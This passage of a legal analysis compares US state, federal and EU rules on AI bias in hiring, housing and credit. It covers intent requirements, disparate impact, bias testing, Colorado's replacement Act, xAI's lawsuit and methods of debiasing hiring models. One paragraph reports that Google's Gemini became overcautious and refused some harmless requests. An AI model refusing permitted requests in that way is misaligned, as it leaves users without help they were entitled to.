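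| Rules | Intent required? | Who must comply | What bias testing is worth | Who can take action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 | Yes | Developers and deployers | A defence, if it uncovers the violation | Attorney general only |
| New York, 2025 amendments | No | Mainly employers and housing providers | Evidence on justification | Private claimants and the state |
| New Jersey, 2025 rules | No | Employers, landlords, lenders and others | Evidence on justification | Private claimants and the state |
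| Illinois, HB 3773 | No | Employers | Not mentioned | Private claimants and the state |
| California, 2025 employment regulations | No | Employers and their agents | Evidence for or against the company | Private claimants and the state |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Depends on the claim under existing law | Mainly employers | A mitigating factor | Private claimants and the state |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Depends on the claim under existing law | Developers and deployers | No defence of its own | Attorney general for disclosure, private claimants for discrimination |
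| EU AI Act | No | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | A duty | Regulators |

### Texas and the intent requirement

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), better known as HB 149, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". It took effect on 1 January 2026. A disparate impact is not enough "by itself" to prove intent, so it can still be used as evidence alongside other facts, as in *Arlington Heights*.

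Because of the word "unlawfully", a Texas court could require either intent to treat people unequally or intent to break discrimination law. The pension fund in *Manhart* meant to charge women more but presumably thought this was legal, so it had only the first kind of intent. If that is enough, a developer that openly uses sex to improve its predictions will be liable. If the second kind is required, that developer might escape liability, and so might an engineer who honestly believed that version A's age cut-off was allowed. The first reading fits federal law better, but the text permits either.

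A separate section on constitutional rights is narrower still. It applies only if infringing those rights was the developer's "sole intent", whereas *Arlington Heights* required only that a discriminatory purpose be one of the motives. A developer that also wanted to make money could argue that the section doesn't apply.

The discrimination section exempts insurers, and the developers of AI systems that insurers use, when other rules on unfair discrimination in insurance cover them. A federally insured bank counts as compliant if it obeys all state and federal banking laws.

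Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. A company that does so, documents the change and revises its policies faces no lawsuit. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it considers incurable, plus up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

The chapter gives no method for counting violations. iTutorGroup allegedly rejected more than 200 people. If each rejection were a separate, incurable violation, the minimum penalty for 200 rejections would be $16 million, but if the age rule counted as a single violation, it would be $80,000. The state would receive the money in either case.

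HB 149 gives unusually strong protection to companies that test their systems. A court cannot hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovers through testing, or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. An internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's. This defence is useful even in a statute about intent, because a company may not know that one of its engineers has secretly coded an age limit. The text doesn't expressly require the company to remove the limit before using the defence, though a court could well treat a decision to keep it as a new violation.

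Releasing version D despite its known gap would probably not violate HB 149 if Texas courts follow *Feeney*. The attorney general could still learn about the gap. If someone complains through the state's website, the office can demand a description of the training data, the metrics the company uses and any known limitations of the system, though the person who complained has no right to see the answers.

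Despite HB 149, employers in Texas can still be sued for disparate impact under the state's older employment statute and Title VII. An employer that uses version B could therefore lose a lawsuit even though the model's developer is not liable under HB 149.

### States that regulate results

New York took the opposite approach on 19 December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed one amendment on employment (Bloomberg Law, *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to Job Bias Law*, 2025) and another on housing (Plural Policy, *A 4040*, 2025). State courts had already accepted disparate impact claims, so Hall, in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, thinks the employment amendment largely codifies existing case law. Its wording still matters for AI in two ways.

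The text published by the New York State Senate covers a practice that "actually or predictably" has a disparate impact. It is often impossible to tell a biased screen from bad luck using only a small employer's own results. But if thousands of people apply to other employers that use the same model, a claimant could argue from their results that the effect on her group was predictable.

As Bloomberg Law describes the defence, the employer must prove that its practice is job-related and that no less discriminatory alternative could meet the business need. Under Title VII, by contrast, the claimant has to find the alternative. This difference could be decisive for version B, because the same data can produce many models of similar accuracy, and an employer would struggle to prove that none of them is less biased. The employer would need the developer's help to prove this, which gives employers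 a reason to demand test results before they buy.

New Jersey's attorney general announced a similar rule two days before Hochul signed, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026). The rule writes disparate impact into the regulations under the state's discrimination law and covers housing and lending as well as jobs.

Illinois regulates the use of AI directly through HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026. The law amends the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination. It covers recruitment, hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The AI provision has no business necessity defence, and courts will have to decide whether to borrow one from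 the rest of discrimination law. Without that defence, an employer could be liable for any unequal effect, including one caused by requiring a licence that the job needs. The new duties fall on employers rather than developers.

California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing ban on discrimination to automated decision systems. Their main addition is that courts judging a claim or a defence can consider whether a company tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and how the company responded. A good test followed by a serious attempt to fix the model should strengthen a company's defence, while ignoring the test, as the developer did in version D, should weaken it. Companies must also keep data from these systems for four years, which would help applicants who sue long after the vendor has changed its model.

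A company that wants credit for its bias testing under California's regulations will probably have to give up privilege over the results and show them to the people suing it. Workday kept its bias tests secret partly because it had not relied on them in its defence.

California also has privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making. They mainly give people notice, access to information, and a way to opt out or appeal. A hiring tool that only assesses ability can be exempt from the opt-out and appeal requirement if it works without unlawful discrimination, so even these rules depend partly on results.

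Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 bars employers from defending against a discrimination claim on the grounds that a machine made the decision. Courts may treat proactive bias testing as a mitigating factor, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Act's first obligations began on 1 October 2026, including a requirement that employers disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI was involved.

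Testing therefore protects a company less in Connecticut than in Texas, where it can defeat the claim completely. Connecticut's approach seems better suited to emergent bias, because a rejected applicant's loss is the same whether or not the company tested. Hall warns that in New York, the results of a bias audit could support a claim against the employer that commissioned it. New York City already requires some employers to publish such audits, though they don't have to act on the results.

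### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

Colorado's first AI statute, SB 24-205 of 2024, fell between the Texas and New York laws. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included both unlawful treatment and unlawful effects.

This is close to ordinary negligence. The developer of version B would probably have broken the law if it had never looked for a gap that any competent test would reveal, whether or not it wanted to exclude women. A developer that tested carefully and fixed what it reasonably could might have complied even if a small gap remained. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact, and developers would have had to warn them about known or foreseeable risks of discrimination.

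Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed the bill in May 2024. In a signing statement, he objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he urged the legislature to reconsider. Industry also objected. In 2025, legislators failed to agree on amendments and moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis then set up a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original Act. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the compromise bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and the Senate gave its final approval by 34 votes to 1. Polis signed it on 14 May, and the 2024 Act never took effect.

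The new Act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk programme and the impact assessments. Developers must instead give deployers documents that describe a system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. That person can then ask to correct factual errors in the data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

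The right to correct data will not help much with emergent bias. An applicant could use it to fix a wrong employment date, but not a score or prediction. If version C penalises her for a real gap in employment, she has no error to correct. A human reviewer could overrule the score, but only if she asks for a review.

The duty to describe known limitations probably applies to version D, because a large gap between men and women looks like a limitation that customers need to know about. It does much less about version B, since a developer that never tested has no known gap to report. The 2024 Act would have penalised a developer for that ignorance, but under the 2026 Act it may be better off than one that tested.

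Liability for discrimination in Colorado now comes from the state's existing discrimination laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) provides that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under those laws for a decision that its system materially influenced. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. The Act creates no new private right of action, so courts will have to decide whether an applicant can sue a vendor that the older laws would not have covered, which is the problem Mobley faced with Workday.

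When both companies are to blame, the court must divide responsibility by relative fault. The Act gives no formula for this, and a disparate impact claim doesn't require fault in the usual sense. A court might look at what each company knew and controlled, as in the earlier example of the pass mark.

The division could also reduce what a claimant recovers. Suppose she loses $50,000 and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the employer. Unless existing law lets her collect the full amount from either, she would have to recover $30,000 from the developer and $20,000 from the employer. If the developer went bankrupt, she could lose the $30,000.

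The Act voids any contract term that would make one company pay for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. A large vendor can no longer use its standard terms to pass the cost of its biased model to a small employer, and a large employer cannot make the vendor pay for the employer's own choices. Both can still buy insurance, and a developer that met its disclosure duties can still ask a deployer to cover claims that arise from a use the developer never intended.

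Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Arnold & Porter puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, but the attorney general can sue immediately over knowing or repeated violations. Complying with the Act is not a defence to a claim under any other law.

Intent may still influence enforcement. When the state published draft rules in October 2026, it promised in the cover letter to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise is not binding and that the state defined neither "egregious" nor "intentional." The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and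 the first obligations.

### The federal objection to Colorado's law

The replacement did not satisfy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In July, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their models' outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. It argued that such distortion could deceive consumers, who expect accuracy, and so violate section 5 of the FTC Act. It also accused Colorado of coercing companies into altering their models, and argued that federal law overrides the state's statute where the two conflict.

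The FTC's main target was the 2024 Act, but Arnold & Porter reports that the agency saw "many of the same concerns" in the new one. The FTC argued that the liability provisions pressure developers to change their outputs. Its proposal also distinguishes between intentional and emergent problems. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that AI "hallucinations", or invented facts, would not by themselves violate section 5, because they come from technical limits rather than design decisions.

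The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August. Twenty-one attorneys general, including those of Colorado and Massachusetts, filed a joint comment on 31 July (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Even a final policy statement could not repeal a state law. A company would have to persuade a court that it couldn't obey both Colorado's law and the FTC Act, or that Colorado's law obstructs the federal one. This seems difficult to prove if the company is open about what it does. A developer that retrains version B to reduce the gap, measures the new model's accuracy and reports both to its customers has not obviously deceived anyone.

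### What federal agencies have stopped enforcing

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and review existing ones. An executive order can direct the government's own lawyers and regulators, but it can't amend a statute or stop a private lawsuit. The order's effect on claimants therefore depends on where each rule came from.

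Protection against disparate impact has weakened least in employment. The EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on AI, plans to repeal parts of the Uniform Guidelines, and told staff in September 2025 to close its pending disparate impact cases. But Title VII itself covers disparate impact, so rejected applicants can still sue after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving permission to go to court. They lose a free investigation by an agency that can demand documents, which matters a great deal when a vendor holds the evidence.

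The loss is greatest under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Liability for discriminatory effects existed only in agency regulations, and in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English, the Supreme Court held that private people could not sue to enforce them. When the Justice Department repealed its regulations on effects in December 2025, private claimants therefore could not enforce them in its place. Other departments had similar rules. People can still sue under Title VI over intentional discrimination.

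Credit law falls between requiring intent and regulating results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rewrote its main regulation on lending discrimination, effective 21 July 2026, and no longer recognises disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Borrowers can still argue in court that the statute covers effects, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. But the statute protects lenders that rely in good faith on the Bureau's official rules, even if a court later finds a rule invalid, so a borrower could persuade a court that the statute covers effects and still lose the case. State law may offer a better route, as it did for Massachusetts against the student lender Earnest.

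In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its regulation on discriminatory effects and leaving the subject to the courts. The proposal matters less than the decision on credit, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact. Without the regulation, tenants could still sue a screening company like SafeRent, but they would lose HUD's detailed explanation of who has to prove what, and judges would have to work that out from case law.

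These changes do not protect intentional bias. The EEOC can still sue over a hand-written age cut-off, and a lender that picks a proxy to exclude a racial group still violates federal law. Private claimants and the states are now the main enforcers against emergent bias. The Justice Department argues in a 2026 legal opinion that Title VII's rule on discriminatory effects is constitutionally suspect.

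### The EU's duty to look for bias

European law already prohibited biased results before the AI Act, because its ban on indirect discrimination does not require proof of intent. The Act adds duties that apply before anyone has complained. It treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

Most duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The developer's training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. If a system continues to learn after release, the developer must also deal with feedback loops, like the one in the policing example. Deployers must arrange human oversight and,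 where they control the input data, make sure it is suitable. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

The EU postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. A European employer that uses version B is already subject to equality law, but the model's developer has no duty under the Act to test it until then.

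European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, which makes it hard to test whether a model treats ethnic groups equally. Under strict conditions, the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use this information to detect and correct bias when other data, such as synthetic data, would not be good enough.

The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups or a substitute for the four-fifths rule. If a developer followed every step and documented that far fewer women than men pass, equality law would still decide whether an employer could justify that difference. Conversely, a developer could break the Act by failing to examine its data even if its model treated everyone fairly. The Act therefore punishes carelessness about bias separately from bias itself, much as *Bridges* did for a British police force.

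The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Someone whom version B rejects will still have to sue, usually the employer, under national equality law. The Act should make suing easier by letting public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, demand the documentation developers must keep. If the documentation is not enough to show whether discrimination occurred, these bodies will be able to request technical tests. A rejected applicant has no such power, but she can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. If the employer refuses, she could try to use the refusal as evidence, as *Meister* allows.

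## Does liability for results push developers to discriminate on purpose?

An employer that uses version B and sees it pass 30% of men but 21% of women has reason to fear a disparate impact lawsuit. Adding a few points to every woman's score would be the quickest way to close the gap, but the employer would then be treating applicants differently because of their sex, which is disparate treatment. Critics of disparate impact law say it creates this temptation everywhere, because almost every hiring criterion affects some group more than another, and making the numbers match is easier than proving that a criterion is necessary. With a model it is even easier, because one change to the software alters the results of thousands of people who will never hear about it. The critics add that if the Constitution forbids a government to discriminate by race, the government shouldn't be able to frighten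 private companies into doing it.

### From a fire department to a voting map

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates, and the ten who scored high enough for the vacancies were all white. The captain exam also had uneven results. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit, so it threw out both sets of results and promoted nobody. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city for disparate treatment.

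They won by five votes to four. The Court held that fear of a lawsuit does not justify discarding results because of race unless the employer has "a strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would lose. The Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative. The Court added that Title VII does not stop employers from considering, before anyone takes a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair chance. Much of the argument about debiasing, which means changing a model to reduce differences between groups, depends on how broadly that remark applies.

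In a separate opinion that no other justice joined, Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but said the Court had only postponed a harder question. In his view, disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because it often makes employers base decisions on racial outcomes, and he doubted that Congress could require this. He considered whether the law could be saved by using unequal results only to expose hidden intent, but he thought the statute might be too broad for that, since it has no defence for employers who acted in good faith.

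His view looked less isolated after *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The universities had good intentions, but the Court did not apply a more lenient test. It reasoned that because places are limited, a preference for some applicants disadvantages others. The same is often true of job interviews. But the universities had considered applicants' own race when deciding whether to admit them. The ruling doesn't settle whether an institution can choose a neutral criterion partly because it knows how different groups will fare.

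*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) came closer to that question. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that voters could challenge a practice for its discriminatory results without proving intent. Lower courts concluded that Louisiana's electoral map, with one majority-Black district, probably diluted Black votes, and the state drew a second. Non-Black voters challenged the new map and won. The Supreme Court held that the Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had turned a test of effects into a test of purpose.

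Banks and colleagues conclude that the less explicit rules in employment and housing may not survive, because even the 1982 amendment, perhaps the clearest instruction Congress ever gave to pay attention to racial effects, could not justify the second district. Still, *Callais* left Title VII's disparate impact provisions in place. Louisiana had also assigned voters to districts by race, while an employer that compares pass rates has not yet made any decision based on race.

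### The Justice Department rereads Title VII

In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency applied them. On 9 June, the office answered that they were not, but it interpreted the statute narrowly enough that, in its view, the statute itself is constitutional.

The office first treated an unequal result as possible evidence of intentional discrimination, and no longer as something an employer must justify for its own sake. The obvious obstacle is *Griggs*, in which the power company lost although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office replied that the company's history created a serious risk of intent anyway. It also reinterpreted the fable the Court cited in *Griggs*, in which a fox and a stork are offered milk in a vessel that only one of them can drink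 from. The office pointed out that whoever made the offer knew and wanted the other animal to go without. But the Court used the fable to explain why equal access to a test may not be a real opportunity, and it said that good intent does not redeem a practice with no connection to the job.

The opinion then relaxed the standard for business necessity. An employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise, and only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" could lead to liability. The developer of version C could easily meet this standard by pointing out that people with employment gaps resign slightly sooner. Presuming that such practices are job-related is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to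 prove its justification.

The office would require claimants to show that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than outside conditions or the employer's other practices, and to allege supporting facts in their first complaint. This would be hard for someone rejected by a model, because she usually knows only her own result.

Finally, claimants would have to prove that another practice works equally well, taking cost and inconvenience into account. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. The alternative to version B described earlier made the same number of mistakes and passed 55 more women, but it also required 50 more interviews. Under the office's standard, the cost of those interviews would probably defeat the claim. The office took the requirement of equal effectiveness from *Wards Cove*, whose treatment of alternatives Congress had rejected. *Wards Cove* had quoted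 it from a 1988 opinion that only four justices joined.

Under these changes, Title VII would do little about emergent bias until somebody pointed it out. Nobody at version B's developer wanted the model to prefer men, so the women it rejected would normally lose in court. They could win if the employer had refused a fairer model that was just as accurate and cost no more. The office thinks such a refusal supports a strong inference that the employer wanted the unequal result.

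The constitutional argument is strongest for race. Courts examine laws that classify people by sex somewhat less strictly, and laws that classify by age hardly at all. The office left disparate impact claims about age out of its opinion. It also insisted that white people and men can bring disparate impact claims on the same terms as others, relying on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Court refused to hold a heterosexual woman to a higher standard of proof than a gay colleague. *Ames* concerned intentional discrimination, but its reasoning would help men who challenge a hiring model that favours women, as several recent language models did in experiments.

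### Whom the opinion binds

Federal agencies usually follow the office's opinions, so this one affects what the EEOC and the Justice Department will investigate. On 30 June, the EEOC also withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The law firm stresses that the office's opinion does not amend Title VII, override the Supreme Court or bind federal courts. Private claimants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws.

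The Justice Department was too reassuring when it announced that businesses could use tests related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups get different results. A judge who follows *Griggs* and the 1991 Act could still hold an employer liable for using version B, and the employer could not defend itself by citing the office's opinion. Title VII does protect an employer that relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC, so if the agency formally adopted the office's standards, private claimants might face a new obstacle even before any court had approved the standards.

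### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Two months before the opinion, xAI had made a similar argument against Colorado. On 9 April 2026, it sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the 2024 AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

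In its complaint, which centred on free speech, xAI (2026) accused the state of trying to embed its "preferred views" in AI systems. The company said the Act would force it to change the training, system prompts and outputs of its language model Grok, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

The federal government joined the case on 24 April and focused on equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the Act required companies to prevent unintended disparate impact but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. It argued that a model's outputs will inevitably differ between groups, and that companies that fear liability will adjust their systems to remove the differences until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

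The government's objection to the exemption is its better argument, because a state that forbids discrimination in one direction and permits it in the other is not neutral. But the exemption was narrower than the criticism suggests. It covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. An employer could have used it to advertise a job more widely, but would have struggled to justify a lower pass mark for some applicants.

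The claim that the Act would have pressured developers to discriminate is weaker, because the Act required reasonable care, not equal results. The Act never took effect, so there is no evidence of what companies would have done, though a nervous company might have removed every gap in results to be safe.

No judge has ruled on any of this. All the parties agreed to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April. The order stops Weiser from enforcing the 2024 Act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, over conduct occurring up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, xAI had filed neither the request nor a new complaint by 16 November.

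Colorado has replaced the Act with a narrower one, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes, and the duties the lawsuit mainly attacked are gone. xAI will have to explain what it still objects to. It could challenge the disclosure duties as compelled speech. The federal government could argue that the new rules on dividing liability still pressure developers, but those rules only apply the state's existing discrimination laws, so the government would in effect be attacking ordinary civil rights law.

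Weiser's office must adopt its rules before the new Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If the office adopted them on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to ask for an injunction. The order is not limited to violations by xAI, so the Act may take effect with nobody able to enforce its disclosure duties. Claims under Colorado's older discrimination laws could still go ahead.

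### How strong is the pressure?

On 1 July, a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply to the Office of Legal Counsel. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they argued that Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities since 1964, whatever the employer's motive. They pointed out that the office relied heavily on Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and passed over the majority's standard, which resolved the conflict between the two halves of Title VII by letting both operate.

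The former officials also said the office had found no evidence that the law pushes employers into decisions based on race. That is a little overstated, since New Haven did what the critics describe. But *Ricci* is one case in more than fifty years of disparate impact law, and the firefighters won it. Other employers responded to the same law by checking whether their tests predicted performance. Nobody seems to have measured which response is more common, and the answer should matter a great deal to anyone who thinks the pressure makes the law unconstitutional.

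Civil rights groups deny that the doctrine imposes quotas. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability* says that it demands only reasonable changes consistent with a business's legitimate needs. That describes the doctrine accurately, but it doesn't fully answer critics who worry about what employers will do to avoid a trial. The four-fifths rule gives employers a convenient number to aim for. The Justice Department even negotiated numerical targets in Meta's settlement over housing adverts for reducing differences by sex and estimated race, though these targets covered who saw an advert, not who got a home.

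The former officials called disparate impact protections "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine what their automated systems do. If the law were weakened, an employer would have less reason to check whether version B works, and men would continue to benefit from a preference that has nothing to do with the job.

Developers also make deliberate adjustments for reasons that have little to do with liability. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era received pictures that included Black and Asian soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for a picture of a footballer, for example, would not always produce the same ethnicity. It had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become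 more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google chose the adjustment but did not intend its worst results, which were emergent in this report's terms. The episode is good evidence that a correction needs as much testing as the bias it is meant to correct. Because the users were not applying for anything, such as a job or a loan, it is poor evidence about the effects of disparate impact law.

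### Four ways to debias a hiring model

Whether debiasing is itself discrimination depends heavily on what the developer changes. The table gives the most likely position under American employment law, though courts have decided very little about models.

| Method | Example | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a faulty feature | Remove version C's penalty after finding that gaps don't predict performance | Safest |
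| Collect better data | Add the records of more women and older employees who did the job well | Safe |
| Choose among equally accurate models after checking group results | Replace version B with the fairer alternative before release | Probably lawful, but contested |
| Set separate cut-offs by group | Pass men at 70 points and women at 67 | Unlawful for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin |

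A developer can easily defend dropping a faulty feature because it would have the same reason to do so whichever group the feature harmed. The defence is weaker if the feature works, as commuting distance did for Evolv, which stopped using it because it correlated with race. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Justice Samuel Alito took a similar view in 2024 of a Virginia high school that adopted race-neutral admissions criteria to change who got in. But he was dissenting from the Supreme Court's decision not to hear the case, and the lower court had upheld the policy.

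Collecting better data can make a tool more accurate for one group without making it less accurate for others. A face-recognition company might, for instance, add photographs of darker-skinned women because its tool makes more mistakes about them. The company considers race when it chooses which photographs to collect, but not when it decides how to treat anyone. Reweighting the existing data, such as by counting each successful woman's record twice during training, is riskier. Banks and colleagues warn that a court following the reasoning of *Ricci* could regard retraining on reweighted data, or switching to a less accurate model with a smaller gap between groups, as racial discrimination.

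**Choosing among equally accurate models** is the main point of disagreement between the two sides. Suppose the developer of version B trains several models, checks each one's results for men and women, and releases the alternative that passes 295 of 1,000 men and 265 of 1,000 women. The same model assesses every future applicant and is never given their sex. Pauline Kim argued in 2022 that race-aware debiasing does not classify people by race and so should not face the strictest constitutional test. On this view, the developer has chosen a rule for everyone without making a decision about any individual. No applicant had a right to version B, since it was only one of many models the developer could have trained.

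Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang predicted in 2020 that American law would probably treat most methods of making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. Their argument is stronger when the number of interviews is fixed. If an employer will interview exactly 500 people, each additional woman takes a place from a man, and the developer picked the model partly because it knew that more women would pass. To a critic, this looks like choosing the model "because of" its effect on a group, which is how *Feeney* defines intent. The developer could reply that it wanted to stop rejecting suitable women and chose the model "in spite of" the harm to men.

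The developer has a better reply in the law on alternatives. Title VII can penalise an employer for refusing an equally good practice that does less harm to a group, so it would make little sense if adopting that practice also broke the law. The Office of Legal Counsel itself treats such a refusal as a sign of discriminatory intent, and it can hardly object to every employer that adopts the alternative. Its opinion doesn't explain how this fits with its warning about neutral steps meant to change the racial balance.

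It also matters when the model is chosen. If the developer compares the models on old applications and picks one before release, it is designing a test, which *Ricci* allows. If an employer runs version B on this month's applicants, dislikes the result and then switches, some of the men who passed will fail, and they can argue, as the firefighters did, that the results were thrown out because of who passed. The cases still differ, because New Haven's candidates had spent months studying for a known exam, while job applicants rarely know which model will screen their CVs. A developer would also be safer if it first set a minimum accuracy in writing and then chose the model with the smallest gap among those that met it. Training towards a fixed share of women would look much more like a quota.

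Separate cut-offs are the clearest case. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer might argue that a CV score is not a "test", but separate cut-offs for CV scores would still fail the standard in *Manhart*.

In the earlier example, men score 60 on average and women 57, with a standard deviation of 10. Pass marks of 70 for men and 67 for women would pass 15.9% of each group. But about 83 in every 1,000 men would score between 67 and 70, and the employer would reject them for being men. British and EU law would normally call this direct discrimination too. Britain lets an employer prefer someone from an underrepresented group mainly as a tie-break between equally qualified candidates.

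Age is different because the federal age statute does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones, as the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004). A lower pass mark for applicants over 50 would therefore not violate that statute, although some state laws also protect younger people.

The ban on separate cut-offs sometimes rules out the more accurate choice, a lower cut-off for women. If version B was trained on the choices of managers who undervalued women, a woman who scores 67 may be as good as a man who scores 70. The employer still can't use her sex to correct for this, so the developer has to repair the score itself, for example by training the model to predict later sales instead of those choices.

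## What accountability should each kind of bias trigger?

American employment law already attaches different consequences to intentional and unintentional discrimination. Someone who proves only unintentional discrimination, known as disparate impact, can get back pay (the wages she lost minus what she earned elsewhere) and a court order against the practice. Someone who proves intentional discrimination can also get compensatory damages for harm such as emotional distress, and sometimes punitive damages. Title VII did not allow either kind of damages until 1991, even for intentional discrimination.

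Section 1981a of Title 42 of the U.S. Code caps the total each claimant can receive in punitive damages and compensation for emotional harm and future financial losses. The cap ranges from $50,000 for an employer with 15 to 100 workers to $300,000 for one with more than 500, and Congress hasn't raised these figures since 1991. Back pay doesn't count towards the cap. Victims of race discrimination can avoid the cap by suing under an older statute, but that statute also requires intent.

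Proof of intent would make a very large difference to the women whom version B rejects. In the earlier example, version B passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. Suppose the employer hires one in ten of the people it interviews, so it hires 30 men and 21 women. If men and women had passed at the same rate, women would have got about half of the 51 jobs, or 4.5 more on average. If each lost job cost a woman $40,000, the total back pay would be $180,000. Nobody can tell which of the 790 rejected women would have been hired, so a court might divide the money equally, giving them about $228 each. With proof of intent, each woman could also seek up to $300,000 from a large employer.

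Version A falls under the federal age statute, which has a separate rule. The statute provides for back pay and doubles it if the employer knew its conduct was illegal or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

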